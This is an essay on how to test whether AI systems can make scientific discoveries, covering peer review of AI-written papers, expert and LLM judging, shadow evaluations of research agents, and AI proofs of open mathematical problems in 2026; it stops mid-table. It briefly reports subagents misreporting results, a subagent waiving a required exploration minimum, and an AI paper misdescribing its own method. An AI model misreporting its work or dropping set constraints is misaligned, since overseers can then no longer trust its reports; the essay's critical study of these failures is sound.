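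Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to send out. The comparison is fair, but deciding which results deserve attention takes judgement and is part of discovery. The team also says it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass peer review, not how often it would.

### One acceptance out of three

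The three papers went to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which had 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the AI's papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45 per cent and above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two did not reach that threshold. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) announced the result. The workshop did not publish the paper, because the team had agreed in advance to withdraw it.

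Workshops are much easier to get into than main conferences. This one accepted 70 per cent of its submissions, and the main conference accepted 32 per cent. If the AI's three papers had been typical workshop submissions, at least one would have got in 97 per cent of the time. In *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. Three typical submissions would do as badly as the AI's, with one acceptance or none, about 22 per cent of the time, so the sample is too small to rank the system against the human authors.

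The workshop's theme, ideas that should have worked but didn't, also helped because a failed experiment can make a good submission. The AI's paper was about training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions they haven't seen. It proposed penalising the network for large changes in its internal numbers from one symbol to the next, and reported that this didn't help.

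Reviewers can miss serious flaws in a paper. Yamada and colleagues inspected the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57 per cent. A network can answer a repeated question from memory, so the test was a poor measure of whether the penalty helped with new questions. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap.

The more favourable of these two reviewers gave the paper a 7 and liked the idea of "squeezing" the network's hidden state, its running memory of what it has read. But the program applied the penalty to the numbers that represent the input symbols, not to the hidden state, and Yamada and colleagues concede that the paper's description could mislead readers about this. The other reviewer gave a 6, with a confidence rating that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. An interrogator able to question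 the system might have uncovered the confusion with a single question about what it had penalised.

Human authors make similar mistakes, and the team doesn't report a comparable inspection of the other 40 submissions. The acceptance is good evidence that the system could produce a paper that passes for ordinary workshop research, but much weaker evidence that it had discovered anything. Sakana AI calls the process "rigorous", which overstates it given these reviews. The team itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and Jeff Clune, one of its senior members, called them "okay but not great".

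The low cost of such papers will make future acceptances harder to interpret. Clune estimated the cost at about $140 per paper. If each paper had only a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer could submit 60 for $8,400 and have a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana's team reported all three of its submissions and submitted to no other venue, but a less scrupulous developer could announce the success and leave out the rejections.

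### An automated reviewer with the opposite faults

Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, which combines five reviews by a language model into one decision. They tested it on past conference submissions and found that its *balanced accuracy* was about the same as that of human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject. The figure for human reviewers comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees.

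| | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer's scores match those of human reviewers, but it makes the opposite kind of error. Human reviewers reject many papers that another committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 of them are good enough. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, including 8 of the good ones, while human reviewers would accept about 20, including 5 of the good ones. As a test of discovery, the Automated Reviewer would therefore wrongly pass about 47 papers, compared with about 15 for human reviewers.

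Lu and colleagues used it to compare papers written with different language models, and found that papers from newer models scored higher. This is encouraging for their approach, but the trend may partly reflect newer models getting better at writing what a language model rates highly.

### Grading by people who know the question

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues wanted graders with more expertise and more time. In their *shadow evaluation*, an agent receives the main research question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. As in Penadés's test of Co-Scientist, the agent can't look up the answer. But it only has to write a paper that the authors would accept at a leading conference, even if its answer differs from theirs.

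Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first paper's question was whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables such as medical records. The alarm had to sound when new data make the model less accurate and stay silent when a change in the data is harmless.

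The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents. For each question, it had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments on GPUs, and web access. It could send drafts to several AI reviewers. The authors rejected both papers.

| | Personality traits | Alarm for TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
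| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents did well at the parts where many people expected them to fail. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Seven had expected them to cherry-pick results, but Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence of it. When subagents misreported results, the main agent caught the errors.

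The first hypotheses were also good, and both sets of authors said they resembled their own early ideas. The work got worse when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, after small experiments with mostly artificial data. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called this "proof by example", because six failures don't show that a seventh approach would fail.

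The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over. The agent working on personality had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents used less than half of their model credit, and both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

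These agents could form plausible hypotheses and run the experiments, but they were poor at judging when they had tested a hypothesis fairly and at deciding what to do after it failed. Kirgis and colleagues found this by reading the agents' logs, and a single score of 1 or 2 wouldn't have revealed it.

### What two rejections can support

Two cases are very little evidence, because a system that succeeded on half of all such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the count, because the same faults also appeared in two earlier trial runs and in a later run with a different model. But all five runs used the same two questions, both from machine learning.

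The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Both original papers' lead authors also co-authored the preprint. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems improving themselves, and that this could influence the research. They included people who disagree with them and released the reviews so others could check the grading.

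A comparison with human researchers would help more. The organisers could give the same question, budget and six days to a few researchers who hadn't seen the original paper, then have the authors grade all the results without knowing which came from humans.

Cong Lu, one of the creators of The AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents had too few guardrails, and that a more constraining system like his own would easily have solved some of the problems (*AI isn't ready to research itself*, 2026). Two-thirds of the colleagues surveyed had also thought that a weak *scaffold*, meaning the software and instructions around a model, might explain a failure.

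Lu is probably right about some of the faults. The AI Scientist divides research into fixed stages and repeatedly gives the model its paper's current and target lengths. Kirgis and colleagues set a 48-hour minimum for exploration but let a subagent waive it. A program could have enforced the minimum and rejected a paper that was too long.

It is less clear that a stricter scaffold would improve the agents' judgement. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent software, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and again ended with weak experiments and no new contribution.

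A scaffold can also help so much that it changes what the test measures. A rule that stops the agent from writing too early is like a supervisor's deadline, but a rule that tells it which failed ideas are worth retrying would supply the judgement that the agent lacked. The evaluation already left out one kind of judgement, as Kapoor told *Nature*, because people had chosen the research questions. The results describe the agents of mid-2026 rather than a fixed limit, and the team plans to test stronger models and better scaffolds.

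### Ideas before and after the work

Experts can also judge ideas before anyone has done the experiments. This is cheaper, and experts can't mark down a good idea because of poor code or a badly written paper. But an idea that sounds good may not work.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI ideas in a study with more than a hundred natural language processing researchers. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the human ideas averaged about 4.5, the AI's about 5.1, and the AI ideas that a person picked as the best about 5.4. The AI's ideas were rated slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their overall scores were not clearly better than those of the human ideas.

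In 2025 Si and colleagues followed this up by having researchers carry out both the AI's ideas and the human ones. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's earlier advantage disappeared. A test that judged only the ideas would therefore have given the AI too much credit.

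### Thousands of scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

The largest study of this kind is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. They removed text that gave those hypotheses away. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses for the same puzzles, and each participating author was asked to rate five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue. Of the 6,749 participating scientists, 5,259 provided the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

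The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Across all the ideas, a hypothesis's probability of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty in the scientists' willingness to pursue it. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability.

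Some of this is probably bias towards the familiar. But the scientists had usually tested their own hypothesis already, and if the evidence had supported it, they had good reason to think that a similar one was true. Their equipment and skills also suited that line of work. The ratings alone don't show how much was bias and how much was knowledge. Ratings from experts who hadn't written the papers would give a better idea. The scientists also knew that all the hypotheses came from an AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated the same ideas from a colleague.

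Bao and colleagues also looked for hypotheses that predict no effect where others would expect one. One example is the idea that no experiment can reveal the Earth's motion through the ether, which helped lead to relativity. Humans proposed such hypotheses in only 0.8 per cent of the papers, and all 26 models proposed them far less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

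The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because the authors could draw on preliminary results that weren't in the prompt. But the gap remained when the models received a paper's whole introduction or could search the web, so missing background is unlikely to explain all of it. A count across thousands of papers revealed this weakness. Raters would not have noticed it, since each saw only five hypotheses and could not tell what kind was missing.

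### Can a language model replace the experts?

LLM judges would make such tests far cheaper. Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any measure, a level at which one set of ratings accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

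The main reason was that the models scored ideas too generously. Scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the human ones 4.36. The models may be biased towards text like their own, but the study can't show this because no scientist rated the human hypotheses for comparison. Experts in Si's first study also found AI ideas more novel, so the low correlations are better evidence against these judges than their preference for AI ideas is.

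A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Given two hypotheses that the same biologist had rated, it picked the one the biologist considered more novel 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 per cent of the time.

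That 61 per cent shows how noisy a single expert's judgement is. Suppose one of the two papers is better and reviewers make independent mistakes. If each reviewer picked the better paper about 73 per cent of the time, two reviewers would agree 61 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right about 83 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five about 88 per cent. A test that relies on expert judgement should therefore use panels. But a larger panel reduces only the mistakes its members don't share. If they all undervalue the same kind of idea, more votes will make the wrong verdict look more certain, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to undervalue that kind of idea too.

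### Do judges reward novelty or familiarity?

It depends on what the scientists are asked. Experts who only rate an idea's novelty can give a high mark to something they would never work on. In the shadow evaluation, the paper on personality traits got 3 out of 4 for originality from an author who rejected it. When scientists are asked which ideas they would pursue, they favor familiar and probable ones, because pursuing an idea takes time and money.

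Neither answer predicts very well which ideas will matter. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 researchers gave 4,451 ratings to AI ideas and scored about a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. A program predicted which pairs of concepts would become highly cited, but the researchers found ideas built from those pairs no more interesting than ideas built from random pairs. Either the program's predictions were poor or the researchers' interest had little to do with later impact.

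*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares the two more directly, by finding published papers on topics similar to the AI's ideas and checking how often those neighbours are cited. The AI's ideas scored 21 per cent lower than human papers that had followed up the same earlier work. But neighbours' citations only weakly predicted the citations of real papers (the correlation was 0.155), and a truly original idea might have no close neighbours.

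Experts' preference for probable ideas is the more serious problem for a test of discovery. Experts are fairly good at recognising when a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, as Nguyen did, so their rejection of careless work deserves weight. Unlikely ideas that turn out to be right are much harder for them to recognise in advance, as X-rays were for Kelvin. Expert judgement is therefore better suited to testing whether an AI can do competent research than whether it can make a radical discovery.

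Researchers could measure the size of this problem by having panels rate a few hundred AI and human ideas, sealing the ratings, and then testing a random sample of the ideas that includes some of the lowest-rated ones. Laboratories normally test only the ideas they like, so they rarely find out which of the others would have worked.

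## Do high scores in mathematics and coding show an ability to discover?

Experts often undervalue unlikely ideas that turn out to be right. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof is correct whether or not a reviewer likes the idea behind it. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which is much stronger evidence about machine discovery than a benchmark score.

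These results also test the reasoning behind Yin's proposal. In 2024 Yin wrote that solving well-defined problems is "very different from making discoveries in scientific research". His main example was coding. Developers had trained CodeLlama-Python on 100 billion tokens of Python code, and he thought it learned to write programs the way a model trained on millions of novels learns to write a novel. He concluded that such a model can't discover what it hasn't been taught.

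That conclusion has turned out to be wrong, at least for mathematics. The distinction between solving problems and making discoveries is harder to dismiss, although Yin's own tests blur it. His sorting and Huffman tests are well-defined problems, and Huffman was answering a question his teacher had set. If finding Huffman's code was a discovery, solving somebody else's problem can be one, provided nobody has the answer yet.

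### Known answers and open problems

| Type of problem | Who has the answer | Where a correct answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Contests and benchmarks | The people who set the problem, and often anyone who looks it up | Memory, practice on similar problems, or reasoning |
| Unpublished research calculations | The expert who set the problem | A known method applied to a new case |
| Open problems | Nobody, as far as experts know | A new argument, or an old one that experts overlooked |

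AI systems now score close to the maximum on many contests and benchmarks. In 2024 Yin was impressed that a Google DeepMind system, trained on a billion generated geometry problems, had solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade the leading physics benchmarks. They found that some of the evaluations were broken and that models were close to the maximum score.

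Contestants have the advantage of knowing that every problem has a solution short enough to find in the time allowed. A researcher working on an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true or whether any existing method can settle it. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical physics, adds that competition problems offer limited evidence of how models use outside information, which researchers do constantly.

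In mathematics, high scores coincided with discoveries. An internal version of Astra solved ten open problems before OpenAI released the model. But Astra also set records in computer use and cybersecurity. When a new model is better at nearly everything, its benchmark scores will rise along with its ability to discover, even if the benchmarks measure something else.

### Fifty calculations that nobody had published

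In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (October 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex software, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web access, it got 46 right.

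Some problems came from experts' private notes. More often, an expert changed part of a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one paper studied a type of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the problem asks for a similar calculation in four dimensions. The expected solution has four steps:

1. Find the paper.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions.
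3. Write a program to solve them, taking care at the end points, where the equations misbehave.
4. Read off the answer.

This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. Each answer is technically new, and some are publishable, but none is pathbreaking.

Leakage is a smaller concern here than in a rediscovery test, but some concern remains because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Most agents scored only slightly lower without web access, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the literature. This doesn't undermine the test, because the literature contains the methods but not the answers.

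The graders compared numerical answers. *PHYRD* warns that numerical agreement doesn't by itself show that an analytical argument is valid, although these numbers are hard enough to guess that a lucky answer is unlikely. Errors in the human solutions used as the answer key were a bigger problem. They led the graders to mark several correct answers wrong at first, and an examiner who trusted the key would have let those marks stand. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, singled out a remark on this by the physicist Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the study, as the most remarkable part.

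TheoPhysEval tests only whether a model can carry out calculations it is given. A physicist first has to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it, and turn those questions into concrete calculations, so Chandra and colleagues don't conclude that Astra is an excellent physicist. At the time of the study, autonomous agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, so near-perfect calculation had not been enough to produce one.

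### How a proof checker marks an open problem

A famous open problem in mathematics is already a prospective test, because nobody knows the answer. Few people would doubt that a solution was new or important, but they would still need to know whether it was correct.

Experts may need months to check a long proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do it:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean, where every term has an exact definition.
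2. The AI writes the proof in the same language.
3. A program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. If one step fails, the proof fails.

Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

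Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the theorem is important. It would accept a proof that 7,919 × 7,927 = 62,773,913 just as it would accept a proof of a great conjecture. A system could therefore generate a million theorems, have Lean accept every proof, and still not discover anything that anybody wanted to know.

### From one conjecture in May to 372 problems in October

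On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) described this as the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points lie in a plane. If neighbouring points in a 10 by 10 square grid are one unit apart, there are 180 such pairs, and most points have four partners. A large grid has more such pairs if the unit is five grid steps instead. Most points then have 12 partners: four in the same row or column, and eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other.

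Erdős used larger distances of this kind to get still more pairs, but he conjectured that the number of pairs could never grow as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as one such power. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

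Mullainathan saw the proof as a conceptual advance that still combined existing ideas. The mathematicians quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentator's blog, were also impressed, and one thought it proved that AI can have original and ingenious ideas. These judgements are compatible because a combination of existing ideas can be original. Many mathematicians had access to the same branches of mathematics, but none had put the argument together in 80 years.

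In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten mathematics problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many failed attempts it had paid for. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI had confirmed the company tried other major problems without success. The ten solutions show that the system can sometimes solve such problems, but nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

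OpenAI did give that number for its next release. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts that solved, or made progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are roughly 9 per cent of the total. No mathematician has attempted 4,000 open problems, so there is no human success rate to compare this with.

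The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it.

People seem to have contributed little while the model was working. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Chandra and colleagues mention that some of the people who prompted agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise, so these people are unlikely to have supplied the decisive idea.

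The Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, is a less clear case. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter, that 10,000 agents found a "singularity", a point where a solution breaks down. But mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents, and a long human research programme had made the result possible. People disagree about who deserves the credit.

### A code that nobody had taught the model

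The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each giving the difference between two unknown whole numbers in clock arithmetic, where counting starts again after a fixed number. For example, *x* − *y* = 2, *y* − *z* = 1 and *x* − *z* = 3 can all be true at once. If the last equation were *x* − *z* = 4, at most two of the three could be true.

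When every equation can be true at once, finding a solution is easy because you can choose one number and work out the others from it. The conjecture says that if only 99 per cent can be true together, even making 1 per cent of them true is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a huge range of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Proofs in this field rely on codes that store a message with a lot of repetition, so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few entries. Two standard ones are the Hadamard code, which turns a five-bit message into 32 entries, and the long code, which turns the same message into more than four billion. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture with these codes stalled.

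Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband quotes her first reactions to the AI's proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper horribly written but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A few weeks later, after studying the proof with Khot and other specialists, she described it more calmly. In the abstract of her talk, which appears in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the innovation a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". She also pointed out parts of the proof that are interesting in their own right, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

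This is strong evidence against Yin's claim that a model can't discover what it hasn't been taught. Specialists knew about Hadamard codes and noise tests but hadn't found the construction that combines them. A defender of the claim could reply that the model had learned about both and only had to combine them, but if that counts as having been taught the answer, then human mathematicians rarely discover anything either.

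Several results also contradicted what experts expected. Most mathematicians had believed Erdős's conjecture, and an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A system that only repeated the majority opinion in its training data would have been wrong about both.

### Algorithms beyond Yin's targets

In the last three of Yin's tests, an AI must find algorithms that people already know, such as a way to sort *n* numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. OpenAI's model beat the best human algorithms for two comparable problems: the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, and multiplying whole numbers. In "The Mathocalypse", Aaronson writes that *n* log *n* had been a barrier for both since the 1960s, and that the new methods take slightly fewer steps.

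The October improvement lowered the power of log *n* from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which for a billion numbers saves far less than one step in a billion. An examiner who timed the programs, as in Yin's sorting test, would never notice. The result matters because it shows that the barrier wasn't real, which only a proof can do.

The improvement in multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers, was much larger. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed to multiply two matrices with 1,000 rows each, ignoring constant factors that can be large in practice.

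| Method | Steps for *n* rows | Steps for 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| School method | *n*³ | 1 billion |
| Volker Strassen's, from the 1960s | *n*^2.81 | 270 million |
| Best kind known before October 2026 | *n*^2.373 | 13 million |
| OpenAI's model | *n*^2.25 | 5.6 million |

In November OpenAI's AI also proved that no method can have an exponent below 2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He was surprised that the AI had found this method, and even more surprised that it could rule out better ones. Yin's tests don't require such a proof, because an agent passes once it matches the human method, even if a much better one exists.

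### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has digested

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. If each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million, but there are 78,498. The hypothesis is that the difference between this kind of estimate and the actual number of primes up to *n* is never much larger than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

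On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised version. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture is that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the *permanent*, a quantity calculated like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus.

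OpenAI published its own proof of VP ≠ VNP later the same day. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two proofs give different lower limits on the work required, so OpenAI's probably isn't a copy. These successes are therefore unlikely to depend on one unusual model or one lucky prompt.

Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied with the Riemann proof until they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. By RAND's "I get it now" standard, the proof isn't a conceptual discovery yet.

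That could change, as it has for other AI proofs. Within about a month, Moshkovitz could explain the new code in a three-hour lecture, though she didn't reach the last part of the argument. The startup Physical Superintelligence used a Claude model to prove a 2009 conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computing, and human experts understood the proof and wrote a clear account of it. A proof may therefore contain a good idea before anyone understands it. An examiner could reasonably award one mark for a correct proof and another for an explanation that specialists can use.

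### How much carries over to chemistry and biology?

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It divides real research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into 43 types of task, with 1,125 questions. The best models scored between 60 and 75 per cent on these questions, depending on the field, while GPT-5 scored 86 per cent on a well-known benchmark of difficult science questions that aren't tied to a project.

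GPT-5's scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. It scored 0.85 on *retrosynthesis*, working backwards from a molecule to simpler ingredients, but only 0.23, or 7 out of 31, on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The spectrum records how atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field respond to radio waves. Finding a structure that would explain all the peaks is abduction, a central part of discovery.

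Song and colleagues also looked at whether progress in mathematics and coding carried over to science. Models that reason at length did better than similar ones that don't. Switching on reasoning raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy in judging whether molecules meet a common guideline for drugs from 0.65 to 1.00. But the gains then flattened, even for models that set new records in coding or mathematics. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its chemistry score from 0.53 to 0.60 and barely changed its other three scores.

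The researchers conclude that discovery requires different abilities, such as formulating problems and interpreting imperfect evidence. They may be right, but a lack of specialist knowledge or software could produce the same pattern. They also think the hardest tasks require models to work closely with specialised programs. The leading models from four companies tended to fail on the same tasks, which suggests gaps in their common training data.

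Even scores on these purpose-built questions didn't reliably predict success on a whole project. In eight projects, models proposed hypotheses, received results from a simulation or other program, and revised their proposals. Models did better than their question scores predicted on one project and worse on another.

| Project | Scores on the related questions | Result of the project |
|---|---|---|
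| Planning a complete route for making a molecule | High | No language model beat older specialised programs, and the older GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 |
| Finding a metal compound whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field | Low | Three models found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 suggestions |

In the second project, a program scored every suggestion, so a model could improve without knowing much about why a compound worked. A chain of reactions leaves less room for error, because one invalid molecule ruins the whole route.

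These models are from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Newer benchmarks test the same weak points. For example, *MolQuest* (2026) tests agents on abductive reasoning about chemical structures, and *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) tests discovery in biology. In the laboratory work described earlier, such as Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs and Claude's enzyme system, people still ran the experiments.

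A success rate of 9 per cent is excellent in mathematics, where a computer can easily discard the failures. A laboratory that tested 4,000 hypotheses at $10,000 each with the same success rate would spend $40 million, about $36 million of it on ideas that didn't work. Experiments are also noisy, so some of the apparent successes would be wrong. Solving mathematical problems therefore shows that a system can produce new ideas, but not that it can decide which few are worth an expensive experiment.

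The cost of experiments can't be the whole explanation, however. Much of theoretical physics needs no laboratory, and agents can do its calculations almost perfectly, yet Chandra and colleagues knew of no major breakthrough by an agent. But they note that agents have solved physics problems that have a precise mathematical statement. The main thing physics lacks is a long list of such problems, because stating them precisely is a large part of the work.

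### Solving problems and choosing them

People chose nearly all the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, and choosing a good problem is also an achievement. Khot is known for proposing the Unique Games Conjecture, which he did not prove but which connected many separate questions about approximate solutions. A system that can only solve such problems would depend on people like Khot to propose them.

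Aaronson complains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) of a "neverending shell game" in which critics raise the standard after each success and deny that they ever doubted AI could do what it has just done. The complaint is fair against anyone who once named a great open problem as the test of discovery. It doesn't apply to Wolf or Hassabis, who both said before May 2026 that proving a conjecture wouldn't be enough.

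Still, mathematicians ordinarily call solving such problems discovery. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s counts as a discovery, even though Pierre de Fermat stated the theorem in the seventeenth century. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) writes that he spent a couple of years of graduate school on one of the problems OpenAI's model solved in August, and that he felt the importance of these problems "in my bones". That work led to some of the papers he is proudest of. If his progress on the problem was discovery, the full solution seems to be discovery too.

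Solving a problem and choosing one also overlap. A long proof requires many smaller choices that the person who posed the problem never made. OpenAI's model had to decide, without being asked for a new code, that one was worth constructing and what properties it needed for the rest of the argument to work. This is choosing questions on a small scale, and the model was evidently good at it.

There is much less evidence about choosing whole problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) reported that some systems had formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. Some AI results from that period were good enough for professional journals, but none was a major breakthrough. OpenAI's October release doesn't show whether a model can choose its own problems, because the company supplied them.

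Mathematicians could test this ability directly by asking a model for 20 conjectures in a field, mixing them with 20 from human specialists, and letting other specialists choose which to work on without knowing which came from the model. A model could propose conjectures and often prove them within hours, but finding out whether other mathematicians build on them would take years.

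## Are there discoveries that language models cannot make in principle?

AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems that people posed, but several researchers argue that language models cannot make other kinds of discovery. If they are right, a test should target those kinds of discovery, because a system could pass every other test and still lack something essential to science. The researchers disagree about whether the missing element is physical experience, a way to evaluate ideas, membership of a scientific community, or a talent for choosing questions. Several of their titles include the word "can't", but most of the arguments apply only to some current systems.

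### Einstein's falling observer

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his argument on the work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided reasoning into three kinds and illustrated them with a bag of beans.

| Kind of reasoning | What you know | What you infer |
|---|---|---|
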